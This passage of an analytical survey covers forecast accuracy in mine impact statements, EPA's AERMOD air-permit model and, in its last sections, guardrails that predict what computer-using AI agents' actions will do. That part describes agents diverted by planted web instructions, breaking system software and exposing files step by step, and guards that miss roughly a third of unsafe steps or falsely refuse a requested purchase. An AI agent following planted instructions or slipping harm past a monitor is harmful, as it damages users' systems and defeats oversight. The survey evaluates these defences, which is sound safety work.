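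Selection can't explain the whole result, however, because even if none of the other 46 mines had caused water to exceed a standard, the 19 that did would still be more than a quarter of the 71.

### Assumed mitigation and the word "significant"

Specialists also put great trust in mitigation for projects other than mines. In about a fifth of the statements that Singh and colleagues reviewed, specialists judged the significance of impacts both before and after mitigation. They proposed measures for 447 significant impacts and considered only 22 of those impacts still significant after allowing for the measures. The other 425, or 95 percent, no longer counted as significant when officials weighed the projects.

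Singh and colleagues found no statement that assessed both how effective the mitigation would be and how uncertain that was. In a typical jurisdiction, about 5 to 11 percent of the mitigation measures came with wording such as "where feasible" or "to the extent possible", which leaves open whether anyone will carry them out.

Whether an impact is "significant" is largely a matter of judgement. About half of the statements used a numerical threshold for some impacts, but every one relied on professional judgement for most or all impacts, and 69 percent did not clearly describe their criteria. An experienced hydrologist may know things that no threshold captures. But when a judgement is unexplained, an auditor who disagrees with it can't tell whether the specialist mispredicted the harm or predicted it correctly and considered it acceptable.

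The median statement reported two significant impacts from the project itself. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this number may be low because the process screens out or improves harmful projects before anyone writes the statement. Their review can't rule this out because it compares statements with research standards, not with outcomes. Mitigation failed at 16 of the 25 American mines, which is evidence against relying on that explanation, at least for mine water.

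An impact can also look insignificant if the prediction covers too short a period. Singh and colleagues examined nine environmental impact statements for mines where acid drainage was a risk. Most predicted impacts for no more than four years after the mine closed, although acid drainage can last for decades or centuries. Only one used a period in line with the research. Every prediction could prove correct for those four years even if a stream turned acidic six years later.

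### Benefits that fell short

Officials who weigh a project's harm against its benefits can wrongly approve it even if they predict the harm perfectly, because they may overestimate the benefits. Suppose they value a mine's environmental damage at $50 million and expect the mine to pay $100 million in tax. If it pays only $34 million, the damage is greater than the benefit that was supposed to justify it.

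In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) audited three coal mines in British Columbia, all in critical habitat for endangered caribou. The mines delivered 34 percent of the forecast corporate tax and 59 percent of the forecast jobs. Collard and colleagues conclude that the approvals rested on inaccurate trade-offs. Officials might still have approved the mines if they had known, accepting the loss of habitat for fewer jobs.

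A wider audit by members of the same group, *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024), covers 27 British Columbia mines approved since 1995. On average, production was 77 percent below forecast. Thirteen of the mines had never operated, and the average counts each of those with a forecast as a 100 percent shortfall. The 11 operating mines with enough data produced about half of what was forecast. Only four operating mines had enough data on jobs, and on average they provided about half of the jobs forecast. Swamp Point, a gravel mine, provided essentially none of its forecast jobs, while the Mt. Milligan copper and gold mine provided 11 percent more than forecast.

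A mine that never opens may also do less environmental damage than predicted, so its missing jobs don't prove that the harm outweighed the benefits. Mines that disturb the land and then close for years are worse. Eleven of the 27 had entered "care and maintenance", a temporary closure with few workers and no obligation yet to restore the site.

Metal prices, which companies can't control, were the most common reason for delays, so a forecast can be badly wrong without any dishonesty. Giving a range would still be more honest. One expert whom Al Bouchi and colleagues interviewed compared these forecasts unfavourably with those in climate science, where forecasters state their degree of confidence. Al Bouchi and colleagues also object that the forecasts usually count gross benefits and leave out subsidies, tax credits and damage to ecosystems. Several coal mines later had tax payments refunded,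 and the federal database of such payments doesn't show the refunds.

### Predictions that nobody can test

In the British audit, Wood and colleagues could not check 377 predictions, mainly because of missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and timing.

A forecast of "no significant effect on groundwater" is too vague to test, as is one that a road "may affect" a wetland. A testable forecast would give a place, an amount and a date, for example that sulfate in a particular well will stay below 250 milligrams per litre until ten years after closure. Vague forecasts can also inflate an accuracy score, because a lenient auditor who tries to check one anyway will find it hard to call it wrong.

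Projects also change after approval. The owner of the Red Mountain gold mine in British Columbia has bought more mining property and is working on combining the mine with another project. If the combined mine pollutes more than Red Mountain's statement predicted, the prediction may have been wrong, or the extra pollution may come from the change to the project.

When a project is delayed, an auditor has to choose between measuring what it delivered on schedule and what it delivered in total. Willow Creek, a coal mine, was supposed to run from 1999 to 2013. It opened in 2005, closed temporarily for eight years in all, and was operating again in 2024. *Does regulation delay mines?* counts only production from 2005 to 2013, so it credits Willow Creek with 18 percent of its forecast production. That figure is a fair measure of whether the benefits came when promised, but it understates the mine's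 total production.

Missing monitoring data is probably the hardest problem to fix afterward. If nobody sampled the water before mining began, a high reading later may have a natural cause. For this reason, Kuipers and colleagues could not confidently attribute high readings to mining at two of their sites. Mines in British Columbia don't have to report how many people they employ, and companies that own several mines often publish only their combined tax. These gaps also distort the averages, because a mine that never opened is known to have employed nobody, while employment at a working mine may be unreported.

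Regulators may also fail to monitor work that rules already require. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Regulating mine rehabilitation* concluded that the responsible department was not effectively monitoring and reporting on compliance with the state's rehabilitation requirements for large mines. If regulators don't know whether a company carried out its promised mitigation, they can't tell whether the mitigation failed or was never done.

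### Whether accuracy has improved

The audits don't show whether predictions have become more accurate. The British one scored predictions as right or wrong, the Australian one measured how close they were, and the American one looked at water standards at a selected group of mines. Differences between their results could come from the method or the kind of project as easily as from the date.

Most recent work does not compare predicted environmental impacts with actual ones. The 2024 British Columbia audit covers timelines and economic benefits but gives no results for water or wildlife. *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance* scores Indian impact reports against a checklist and finds that they identify impacts well, but a report can meet every item and still predict the wrong concentration. Muspitasari's 2024 thesis on the Netherlands, Iceland and Denmark, *Environmental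 Assessment Follow-up in Energy Infrastructures*, describes a continuing reluctance to compare actual impacts with predicted ones after consent.

Al Bouchi and colleagues propose that every new mining approval in British Columbia require annual comparisons of actual jobs, tax and production with the forecasts, published in one registry. The same condition could cover water quality. They also want forecasters to use the record of similar mines instead of relying on models alone. This is similar to Smith and Winkler's remedy of adjusting an estimate toward what is typical. If similar mines have created half the jobs forecast, a new forecast of 400 should be reduced to about 200 unless the company can show why its mine is different. Only four operating mines have usable job figures so far, so the size of that correction would be little better than a guess.

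## Air pollution models that decide permits

The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to specify which models applicants for air pollution permits should use. For a wide range of sources, including most smokestacks, the required model is AERMOD, which EPA adopted in 2005. It predicts pollution up to 50 kilometres away. EPA's *Guideline on Air Quality Models; Enhancements to the AERMOD Dispersion Modeling System* (2024), which regulators often call Appendix W, sets out the rules for using it.

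### From smokestack to permit

A company that wants to build a major source of air pollution, such as a power plant, must show that the source won't cause or contribute to a violation of national air quality standards. The company has to predict the pollution because nobody can measure it before the source is built.

AERMOD works hour by hour. From the emission rate, the stack, the weather, the terrain and nearby buildings, it calculates the concentration of a pollutant at many points on the ground. It belongs to a family of models that treat a plume as densest along its centre line and thinner toward the sides, following a bell curve. In the simplest version, the concentration at ground level is

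$$C = \frac{Q}{\pi\, u\, \sigma_y \sigma_z}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{y^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right) \exp\!\left(-\frac{H^2}{2\sigma_z^2}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the emission rate, $u$ the wind speed, $y$ the sideways distance from the centre line, and $H$ the height of the plume. The plume's width and depth, $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_z$, grow with distance from the stack. AERMOD is more elaborate, especially for sunny days, when rising and sinking air distorts the plume.

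The company usually starts with a screening model, which assumes the worst weather. If that result is low enough, the analysis can stop. Otherwise the company runs AERMOD with actual weather data. If the plant's own contribution still looks large enough to matter, the company adds background pollution from nearby plants, traffic and natural sources. The permitting authority then compares the total with the standard.

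Suppose the standard is 200 micrograms per cubic metre, the background is 60, and AERMOD predicts that the plant will add 120. The predicted total is 180, so the plant passes. But if the plant really adds 150, the prediction was 20 percent too low, the true total is 210, and the permit is a false permission. Predicting 20 percent too high can cause a false refusal. If AERMOD predicts 150 for a plant that would really add 125, the plant fails at 210 although the true total would be 185.

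EPA describes errors of 10 to 40 percent in the highest predicted concentrations as typical. In the example, if the prediction were 40 percent too low, the true total would be 260. Yet the comparison with the standard includes no allowance for the model's error, and EPA tells users not to round the modelled concentrations before comparing them.

The choice of background can matter as much as the model. With a background of 85 instead of 60, the first plant would have failed. In the 2024 revision, EPA replaced an ill-defined test for deciding which nearby sources to model with steps for estimating the background. The steps still leave room for professional judgement, and some commenters complained that they don't remove the ambiguity.

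### How EPA scores a model

The test that EPA uses to compare models is in EPA's *Protocol for Determining the Best Performing Model* (1992). Evaluators run a model for places where somebody has measured the pollution, and compare the highest predicted concentrations with the highest observed ones. A single highest reading is erratic, so they use the robust highest concentration, which estimates the peak from the top $N$ values:

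$$\text{RHC} = X_N + (\bar X - X_N)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{3N-1}{2}\right)$$

$N$ is normally 26, $X_N$ is the 26th highest value, and $\bar X$ is the average of the 25 values above it. If the 26th value is 100 and the average of the top 25 is 130, the robust highest concentration is about 210. A faulty instrument that added 50 to the top reading would raise this figure by only about 7.

Evaluators then calculate the fractional bias from the observed value $O$ and the predicted value $P$:

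$$\text{FB} = \frac{2(O-P)}{O+P}$$

A bias of zero means a perfect match, and the extremes are $-2$ and $+2$. A bias of $+0.67$ means the prediction was half the observed value, and $-0.67$ means it was double.

The protocol begins with a screen, which uses the average and the spread of the 25 highest values. EPA may drop a model whose bias exceeds 0.67 in either direction, though it admits that it has no completely objective basis for that cut-off. Models that survive receive a composite score, where AFB is the fractional bias without its sign and lower is better:

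$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,\overline{\text{AFB}}_{1\text{h}} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{\text{AFB}_{3\text{h}} + \text{AFB}_{24\text{h}}}{2}$$

For the one-hour term, evaluators sort the data by monitor and by six kinds of weather, calculate the bias for each combination, and take the average. The other two terms compare the highest predicted and observed 3-hour and 24-hour concentrations anywhere in the network. They get twice the weight because they are closest to what the standards limit. To see whether a difference between two models' scores could be due to chance, evaluators recalculate the scores for many artificial years assembled from randomly chosen three-day blocks of the real year.

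This procedure can find the best of several models, but even the best may not be good enough for a particular permit. A model that always predicted half the true value would barely pass the screen. If such a model predicted 120 in the example, the true contribution would be 240 and the total 300, against a limit of 200. The score also drops the sign, so it penalizes overprediction and underprediction equally, although only underprediction leads to false permissions.

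### Why the peaks don't have to match in time or place

The evaluators compare the highest predicted and measured 3-hour and 24-hour concentrations, even if the model predicts the peak on the wrong day or at the wrong monitor. EPA reasons that for a short-term standard, the "precise time, location and meteorological condition is of minor concern" compared with how high the concentration gets.

A model could predict a plume's strength exactly and still do badly in an hour-by-hour comparison, because a small error in wind direction puts the plume in the wrong place. Suppose a plume has a crosswind spread ($\sigma_y$) of 80 metres one kilometre from the stack. An error of five degrees in the wind direction moves its centre line there by 87 metres, which lowers the prediction for a monitor on the true centre line by about 45 percent.

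But a model can also predict the right peak for the wrong reasons. The protocol's worked example compares MPTER, which EPA preferred at the time, with a more advanced model at four Midwestern power plants. At the Paradise plant in Kentucky, MPTER's bias for the highest 3-hour concentration was only 0.09. When the evaluators sorted the hourly data by monitor and weather, MPTER's average bias was 1.25, or about a fourfold error. Over all the plants, MPTER scored 0.43 and the other model 0.54, where lower is better, even though the other model did better on the sorted hourly data. Errors that cancel at one plant may not cancel at another with a different stack or climate, and a permit application usually concerns a plant that nobody has tested.

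A permit can also depend on the time and place of a predicted violation. When the combined analysis predicts one, the authority asks whether the new plant contributes to it at that time and location. If AERMOD predicts the right peak but in the wrong hour, when the wind was different, the authority could clear a plant that is partly responsible. Comparing unmatched peaks doesn't test for this mistake, and comparing the sorted hourly data tests for it only indirectly.

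*A suggested method for dispersion model evaluation* makes a different criticism of the emphasis on short-term peaks, arguing that evaluators should check whether a model reproduces average patterns in hourly concentrations. Models like AERMOD predict the average result of repeating the same conditions many times, whereas an observed peak is partly due to chance. Even a perfect model of the averages would therefore tend to predict peaks that are too low, and a model that matches the peaks may be overpredicting the averages. Comparing average patterns seems the better test of the science, but people breathe the air during the actual peaks, so a regulator has good reason to test those as well.

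### What the field studies found

Perry (2005), the main published evaluation, compared AERMOD with measurements from 17 field studies. In some, researchers released a tracer gas and collected it at set distances. At Prairie Grass in Nebraska, for example, they sampled 44 ten-minute releases 50 to 800 metres away. In others, monitors recorded sulfur dioxide around a working plant for months. At the Kincaid plant in Illinois, 30 monitors collected about six months of data.

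EPA writes in the Guideline that AERMOD's errors in peak concentrations were consistently within 10 to 40 percent. The newer figures in EPA's *AERMOD Model Evaluation* (2024), which covers 15 of the 17 studies, are a little less reassuring. They include several runs for each site, with different weather inputs. Taking the runs that used measured turbulence where it was available, and an adjustment for light winds elsewhere, 26 of the 32 predicted peaks were within 40 percent of the observed ones. The other six were not:

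| Site | Period | Predicted peak as a share of the observed peak |
|---|---|---|
| Duane Arnold, Iowa (24-metre release) | 1 hour | 33% |
| Millstone, Connecticut (48-metre stack) | 1 hour | 42% |
| Baldwin, Illinois | 1 hour | 150% |
| Bowline, New York | 24 hours | 150% |
| Test reactor, Idaho | 1 hour | 155% |
| Martins Creek, Pennsylvania | 24 hours | 181% |

AERMOD did much better elsewhere. At Kincaid, it predicted a 3-hour peak of 615, and the observed peak was 618. At the Lovett plant, in hilly country in New York, all three predicted peaks were within about 12 percent of the observed ones. Altogether, 19 of the 32 predictions were too low, but 12 of those were low by less than 20 percent.

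EPA ran this evaluation mainly to check that a new version of AERMOD performed as well as the previous one, and the two gave practically identical results. EPA skipped the protocol's screen and calculated composite scores for only seven sites. The 24-metre release at Duane Arnold has a fractional bias of 1.0, well beyond the screen's cut-off of 0.67. The screen wouldn't formally apply to that release, because the screen uses 3-hour and 24-hour averages and the Duane Arnold data are hourly tracer measurements.

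### Buildings and light winds

All six of the large errors occurred at the eight of the 15 sites where EPA's evaluation lists building downwash, in which wind flowing over a building drags a plume toward the ground. This doesn't prove that buildings caused the errors, since Martins Creek also has tall stacks and mountainous terrain. But EPA lists the building calculations among its priorities for improvement, and AERMOD already contains two sets of experimental changes to them.

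Light wind is a more basic problem because the plume formula divides by wind speed, so the predicted concentration grows without limit as the wind dies down. EPA handles this by treating hours with wind below a threshold as calm. AERMOD sets the concentration to zero for those hours and leaves them out of the average, but it always divides a 24-hour total by at least 18.

Suppose 12 hours of a day are calm and the predicted concentration in each of the other 12 is 150. AERMOD's daily average is $12 \times 150 / 18 = 100$. If the air was just as polluted during the calm hours, the true average was 150. With a limit of 120, the plant would wrongly pass. EPA acknowledges that long calm periods often produce high concentrations over wide areas and that models of this kind often don't apply to them. It recommends considering other techniques case by case. But the permitting authority has to notice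 the problem, because a zero that means "no prediction" looks the same as a zero that means clean air.

When the wind is light but not calm, users can apply an adjustment that changes how strongly the model assumes the wind stirs the air near the ground. At the Westvaco paper mill, in a Maryland river valley, the observed hourly peak was 2,757. EPA got a prediction of 2,460 using measured turbulence and no adjustment. Without the turbulence data, the prediction was 2,091 unadjusted and 1,252 with the adjustment. EPA permits either setting, so an applicant who hadn't measured turbulence could have more than doubled the error by choosing the adjustment. EPA concludes that including turbulence data matters more than the adjustment. AERMOD has had other low-wind settings since 2012, but they are still experimental and can't be used for ordinary permits.

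### Getting another model approved

An applicant who thinks AERMOD is wrong for a site can ask the regional EPA office to accept an alternative. Of the three situations in which EPA allows this, the simplest is when the alternative's results are within 2 percent of AERMOD's. Another is when a statistical comparison with measured air quality shows that the alternative performs better for that application.

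If EPA has no preferred model for the situation, an alternative model needs a scientific peer review, a sound theoretical basis for the problem, adequate input data and an agreed protocol. Tests must also show that it isn't inappropriately biased, which for permits means that it should not tend to underestimate pollution. EPA's Model Clearinghouse, which coordinates these decisions nationally, must agree in writing to every use of an alternative model. Even a modified version of AERMOD counts as an alternative if the changes affect its predictions.

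These conditions matter because requests to use another model are more likely to come from applicants whose plants fail with AERMOD, and some of those plants should fail. Requiring evidence from measurements makes it harder for applicants to keep trying models until one gives the answer they want. It also makes it difficult to get another model approved for a new plant, which has no emissions to measure.

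In rare cases, an applicant can rely on air quality measurements instead of a model, but only for changes to an existing source. The monitors must be placed to measure the highest concentrations and must have collected at least a full year of valid data.

### Cautious inputs, few sites and reused data

One objection is that the inputs are so cautious that harmless plants fail. Screening models assume the worst weather, and permit analyses generally assume that a plant emits as much as its permit would allow. EPA responds that screening only saves effort, since a plant that fails it can still pass with AERMOD. That is reasonable, but it means that the final result for a borderline plant no longer assumes the worst weather.

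Assuming maximum emissions may make up for some underprediction. The field studies can't show how much, because researchers ran the models with actual emissions, often with weather data from a tower at the site. They tested AERMOD with better information than an applicant usually has about a future plant.

The small number of field sites is a harder problem. Only one of the 15 databases, from Indianapolis, is urban. EPA concedes that limited data puts "practical limits" on assessing performance, which it says makes scientific peer review and tests of individual processes especially important. Reviewers can catch bad physics but can't say how large the error will be in a city or valley where nobody has taken measurements.

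Another worry is that developers have fitted the model to the data used to judge it. EPA forbids users to calibrate AERMOD to local measurements because it considers hour-by-hour comparisons too uncertain to be a good guide. The ban also stops an applicant from adjusting the model until the plant passes. It doesn't apply to the developers, who tried early versions on five field studies, including Prairie Grass. After peer review, they added two more databases and changed how the model treats plumes in stable air. EPA still uses many of the same studies to judge new versions, so those studies have become a less independent test. Oreskes and colleagues warned of a similar problem with groundwater models.

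Since 2018, EPA has released proposed changes to the regulatory model early so that outside experts can test them. A change needs peer review and a performance evaluation before EPA can adopt it. New measurements would help even more than additional reviewers, but permitted plants seldom supply them because, as EPA notes, ordinary monitoring networks are rarely dense enough to show the effect of a single source.

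## A guardrail that predicts what a computer-using agent's action will do

Researchers first tried to limit the side effects of artificial agents in small simulated worlds, such as a grid containing a vase. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. It penalises breaking the vase, for example, because nothing can restore it. Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

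Such effects are much easier to calculate in a grid than on a real computer with a browser, an email program and thousands of files, so some newer designs use a large language model to predict what an action will do. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes one for computer-using agents, which are programs that operate a computer by clicking and typing as a person would.

### From a proposed action to a verdict

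Suppose an agent has to run a project that needs a different version of Python. The agent could install that version in a separate environment just for the project, but it upgrades the operating system's own Python instead. The project now runs, but the package manager and other services that relied on the old version break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. A guard that checks only the current screen would probably allow the upgrade, because it solves the immediate problem.

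SafePred checks each action before the agent takes it. To predict the action's consequences, it prompts a general-purpose language model, Qwen3-Max in the main tests, to act as a world model. The model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, a set of safety policies, up to seven recent steps and the agent's current plan. A language model extracts the policies from supplied documents and merges duplicates, and Chen and colleagues add a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.

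The model then writes two predictions in words. The short-term one describes what will change on the screen, such as a dialog opening or a file being saved. The long-term one describes whether the action will help or hinder the task, create obstacles or do something irreversible. For the Python upgrade, the short-term prediction might be that the new version will appear in the terminal, and the long-term one that system tools may stop working. SafePred doesn't simulate the steps in between, which avoids errors that build up from step to step but leaves no intermediate predictions to check.

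Next, the model lists the policies that the action would violate and explains why. A fixed rule converts the list into a risk score. If $V_t$ is the list of violated policies, the gate allows the action when

$$r_t = \phi(V_t) \le \tau$$

where $\phi$ is the fixed rule and $\tau$ is the threshold, 0.7 in the published examples. In those examples, every blocked action scored 0.8 and every allowed one scored 0, whether the blocked action violated one policy or two. So the score works more like a yes-or-no verdict than an amount or probability of harm, and there is little in it to calibrate.

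If the gate rejects an action, the agent receives the explanation and a suggested alternative. It then revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a fixed number of attempts. Each retry is another chance for the gate to approve a harmful action by mistake, as in the earlier retry calculation, although good advice may lead the agent to a harmless one.

In one published case, an agent had written a script and was about to run it with administrator rights. The model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the password prompt. SafePred blocked the action and advised the agent to let the user enter the password, and the agent waited. The blocked action included only the keystrokes up to running the script, so the prediction about the password was a guess at the agent's next move. The guess was plausible, but nobody can tell whether it was right because the action never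 went ahead.

### Compliance and completed tasks

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks. OS-Harm has tasks in office programs, a browser, an email program and a code editor. Some contain planted instructions meant to divert the agent, and in others the agent may do harm through its own bad decisions. WASP has tasks on GitHub and Reddit pages that contain planted instructions. Judging from the reported percentages, they used 100 tasks from OS-Harm and 84 from WASP. They counted a task as compliant if the agent broke no safety policy.

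| | OS-Harm: compliant | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: compliant | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety instructions | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

HarmonyGuard, an earlier guard by some of the same researchers, judges actions against policies without predicting their consequences. Its overall score on the WASP benchmark is reported as 92.9 percent, but its scores on the benchmark's four equal parts average 90.5 percent. If the lower figure is right, SafePred's lead over HarmonyGuard is larger than reported.

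The number of tasks with violations fell from 13 to 1 on OS-Harm and from 38 to 2 on WASP. The agent also completed more tasks with SafePred than without it, which is unusual for a safety measure. SafePred nearly doubled the amount of text the models had to process and about tripled the running time, though HarmonyGuard took just as long.

The larger fall in violations came on WASP, where predicting an action's effects may matter least. If a web page contains instructions to do something the user never asked for, a guard can recognise the problem by comparing the agent's action with the task. HarmonyGuard removed most of the violations that way. On OS-Harm, giving the agent general safety instructions raised compliance to 95 percent, though the agent completed fewer tasks.

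Some of the improvement may also come from the feedback the agent gets after a refusal. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard that judges an action from the current screen and, if it blocks the action, sends the agent feedback so that it can revise. This process is much the same but involves no prediction, so a fair test of whether prediction helps has to keep the blocking, feedback and revision and remove only the prediction.

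### Scores for verdicts, not predictions

A language model judged whether each task was compliant and whether the OS-Harm tasks were completed, while fixed rules determined completion on WASP. Using one language model to guard an agent and another to grade it could hide mistakes that both tend to make. For example, if neither model recognizes that a command disables backups, both will classify it as safe.

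Chen and colleagues also took the safety policies for each benchmark from the paper that introduced it. This is reasonable for comparing guards that receive the same rules, but it means SafePred's rules already listed the kinds of harm the test would count. A company that writes its own policies may leave out a kind of harm that later matters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their failure analysis that unclear policies limit the guard even when its predictions are accurate.

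The agent in all these tests was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer agent would probably make fewer simple mistakes, so the guard would have fewer violations to prevent, and the remaining ones might be harder to foresee. Guards would still be needed, though. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models controlling robots, and the share of runs with actual or potential harm ranged from 9 to 77 percent.

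In another test, each guard classified steps from recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe, and every step already had a label to check against. SafePred was right 90.6 percent of the time, and HarmonyGuard, the best of the guards that don't predict, was right 89.5 percent. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the safe steps.

Chen and colleagues don't report the recall of harm, but these figures determine it for any given share $p$ of unsafe steps. Writing $R$ for recall,

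$$0.906 = 0.955\,(1-p) + pR, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = 0.955 - \frac{0.049}{p}$$

If 20 percent of the steps were unsafe, SafePred caught about 71 percent of them and HarmonyGuard about 68 percent. If 40 percent were unsafe, SafePred caught about 83 percent. The unsafe share can't have been much below 16 percent, because the reported scores of the weakest guard, GuardAgent, would then be impossible. At 16 percent, SafePred would have caught about 65 percent, so it could have missed about a third of the unsafe steps despite its accuracy of 90.6 percent.

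None of these tests compares a predicted consequence with what actually happened. A guard can reach the right verdict from a wrong prediction. For example, it might block the Python upgrade because it predicts that the project will fail, when the real danger is to the package manager. It can also predict correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

The smaller version, SafePred-8B, has the same gap in its training. Chen and colleagues trained it on about 1,400 predictions that larger models had written for OS-Harm tasks, so it learned to imitate those predictions rather than match observed results. It scored 94 percent for compliance on the same benchmark, one percentage point below the score for the general safety instructions.

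Models that predict an action's effects can be tested directly. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict the next state of a text-based environment, and cites a study in which such models predicted single steps with about 99 percent accuracy in clearly structured text games. Predictions about web pages and conversations are harder to score, because several different descriptions of the next state can be correct.

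For a computer-using agent, testers could copy the virtual machine before an action, run the action in the copy and ask people to check each predicted change. They could also do this for actions the guardrail refused, which is seldom possible with a mine or an air strike. Delayed effects would take more work to check, since someone would have to keep using the copy long enough to notice, for example, that its package manager no longer worked.

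### The long-term success rate

Chen and colleagues argue that prediction is especially useful against delayed harm. To test this, they selected 44 OS-Harm tasks, using criteria such as whether an action could make later problems harder to detect or create a hidden security weakness. Judging by their names, these appear to be 22 tasks in two versions each.

The paper reports that the agent completed 35.0 percent of the 44 long-term tasks with SafePred. That would be 15.4 tasks, which is impossible. The figure is also SafePred's completion rate for all 100 OS-Harm tasks, so someone probably copied it into the wrong row. The correct figure is probably 25.0 percent, because the agent completed 35 tasks overall and 24 of the 56 short-term tasks, which leaves 11 of the 44 long-term tasks. For every other method in that comparison, the long-term and short-term counts add up to the overall count.

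| 44 tasks with long-term risk | Compliant | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 41 | 10 |
| General safety instructions | 44 | 1 |
| HarmonyGuard | 41 | 3 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 (corrected) |
| SafePred without its long-term prediction | 41 | 10 |

With the correction, SafePred's gain in completed tasks over an unguarded agent shrinks from about 12 percentage points to one task. Removing the long-term prediction also reduces the number of completed tasks by one, and it brings back three violations. These violations are weak evidence that the prediction prevented harm, because if it made no difference, each would be equally likely to occur with or without it, and the chance of all three occurring without it would be $(1/2)^3$, or one in eight.

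SafePred looks better than the alternatives at keeping the agent useful. With general safety instructions, the agent also complied perfectly on these tasks, but it completed only one of them.

"Long-term" describes the danger in these tasks, not the length of observation. The harm, such as a stranger exploiting insecure code, generally comes after the run ends. Chen and colleagues write that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and don't represent delayed or cumulative harm, and they call for new benchmarks that do.

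### Four later designs

Later guards differ in what they predict and in how much their tests reveal about the predictions.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) places the guard on the server that supplies an agent with tools. The guard predicts the state that a requested tool call will produce and classifies it as safe, unsafe or critical. In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but an available tool could cause serious harm. The guard blocks calls predicted to lead to an unsafe state, and otherwise removes dangerous tools from the next list the agent sees. For example, an agent that has just gained administrator access might no longer be offered the tool that switches off the firewall.

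They trained the model partly on recorded next states, then judged the guard by the results of whole tasks. On ToolEmu, where GPT-4o simulates the tools' responses, the safety score of a GPT-4o agent rose from 0.42 to 0.99, while its usefulness fell from 0.25 to 0.22. With a smaller agent, safety fell from 0.98 to 0.80 when they left out the training stage that teaches the guard how the environment behaves. This is indirect evidence that learning to predict helps, but the same stage also taught the guard to identify unsafe steps. Two of the researchers checked the automatic grader on 144 cases and agreed with its safety judgment in 98 percent of them.

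*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) predicts in words, instead of pixels, what a phone's screen will show after a tap, and then labels the action safe or unsafe. With one agent, the guard raised a combined score for safety and usefulness from 0.191 to 0.596. The paper also tests the predictions themselves, which is closer to validating the model that predicts consequences.

One training example shows why an accurate prediction isn't enough. A user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, and the agent is about to press the checkout button. The model predicts that this will open the payment page, which is reasonable, but the example labels the action unsafe because the payment is unauthorised. Many users would call that a false refusal, since they had asked for the purchase and pressing the button would only take them to the page where they could pay.

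In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next and what will probably result. The guard then uses the summary to decide whether to stop the agent. Training rewarded the guard for summaries that resembled the recorded continuation and for summaries that helped it reach the right verdict. The continuations came from simulated runs in which a language model invented the tools' responses, so the guard learned to predict what happens in a simulation.

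Their most useful experiment varies the summary. These are the average rates at which harmful attempts succeeded on three benchmarks:

| Guard | Harmful attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2% |
| Without a summary | 12.3% |
| With its own predicted summary | 7.2% |
| With a summary of the true continuation | 5.2% |

The guard provided most of its protection without any summary. Adding the predicted summary removed another 5.1 percentage points, and a perfect one would have removed 2.0 more. The comparison may somewhat overstate the prediction's value, because the guard had learned to decide with a summary and could do worse without one. Each result also comes from a single run. But the comparison separates the prediction's value from that of the rest of the guard, which SafePred's headline scores cannot do. Xiong and colleagues don't report how closely the predicted summaries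 matched the true ones.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a compact numerical summary of the run so far, rather than a description in words, and predicts how the next action will change it. It produces two scores, one for immediate danger and one for danger that builds up gradually. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose the file. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

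Lin and colleagues tested DreamGuard by replaying recorded runs whose steps a language model had labelled and two people had reviewed. On new runs from the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard flagged 96.3 percent of the harmful runs and 3.7 percent of the harmless ones. On three other benchmarks, it flagged 74 to 77 percent of the harmful runs and 10 to 29 percent of the harmless ones with the same threshold. On one benchmark, predicting the next state mainly helped the guard avoid false alarms. Without the prediction, it caught about as many harmful runs, but false alarms rose from 9.8 to 25.4 percent.

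Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on the same four benchmarks, where it flagged only 15 to 38 percent of the harmful runs. On two of them, it flagged a larger share of harmless runs than of harmful ones. These figures may understate what SafePred can do, because Lin and colleagues were testing a competitor and many of the runs involve tool calls instead of the screens it was built for. The results still suggest that 99 percent compliance on OS-Harm is weak evidence of SafePred's recall elsewhere. An independent experiment, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), found that such predictions can be unreliable and that even reliable ones may not change what the agent does. A good score on ordinary mistakes also doesn't show that the predictor would withstand someone deliberately trying to mislead it.

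## An experiment on whether predictions make agents safer

The developers of SafePred and similar guards mostly tested each guard as a whole, so a good score could have come from its predictions, its blocking or its feedback. Weixiang Zhao and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology tried to separate these effects in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, published in November 2026. They tested whether agents become safer as predictions get more control over them, how reliable the predictions are, and whether the agents' choices depend on what the predictions contain.

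### Advice and gates

Zhao and colleagues compared three settings. Without predictions, the agent chooses an action and takes it. With advice, the agent may query a world model about the effects of a proposed action, and may ignore the prediction. With a gate, the world model checks every eligible action before the agent can take it. If the gate blocks an action, the agent gets an explanation and proposes another, which the gate also checks, as in the design by Chen and colleagues. In the main comparison, the same language model acts as both agent and predictor.

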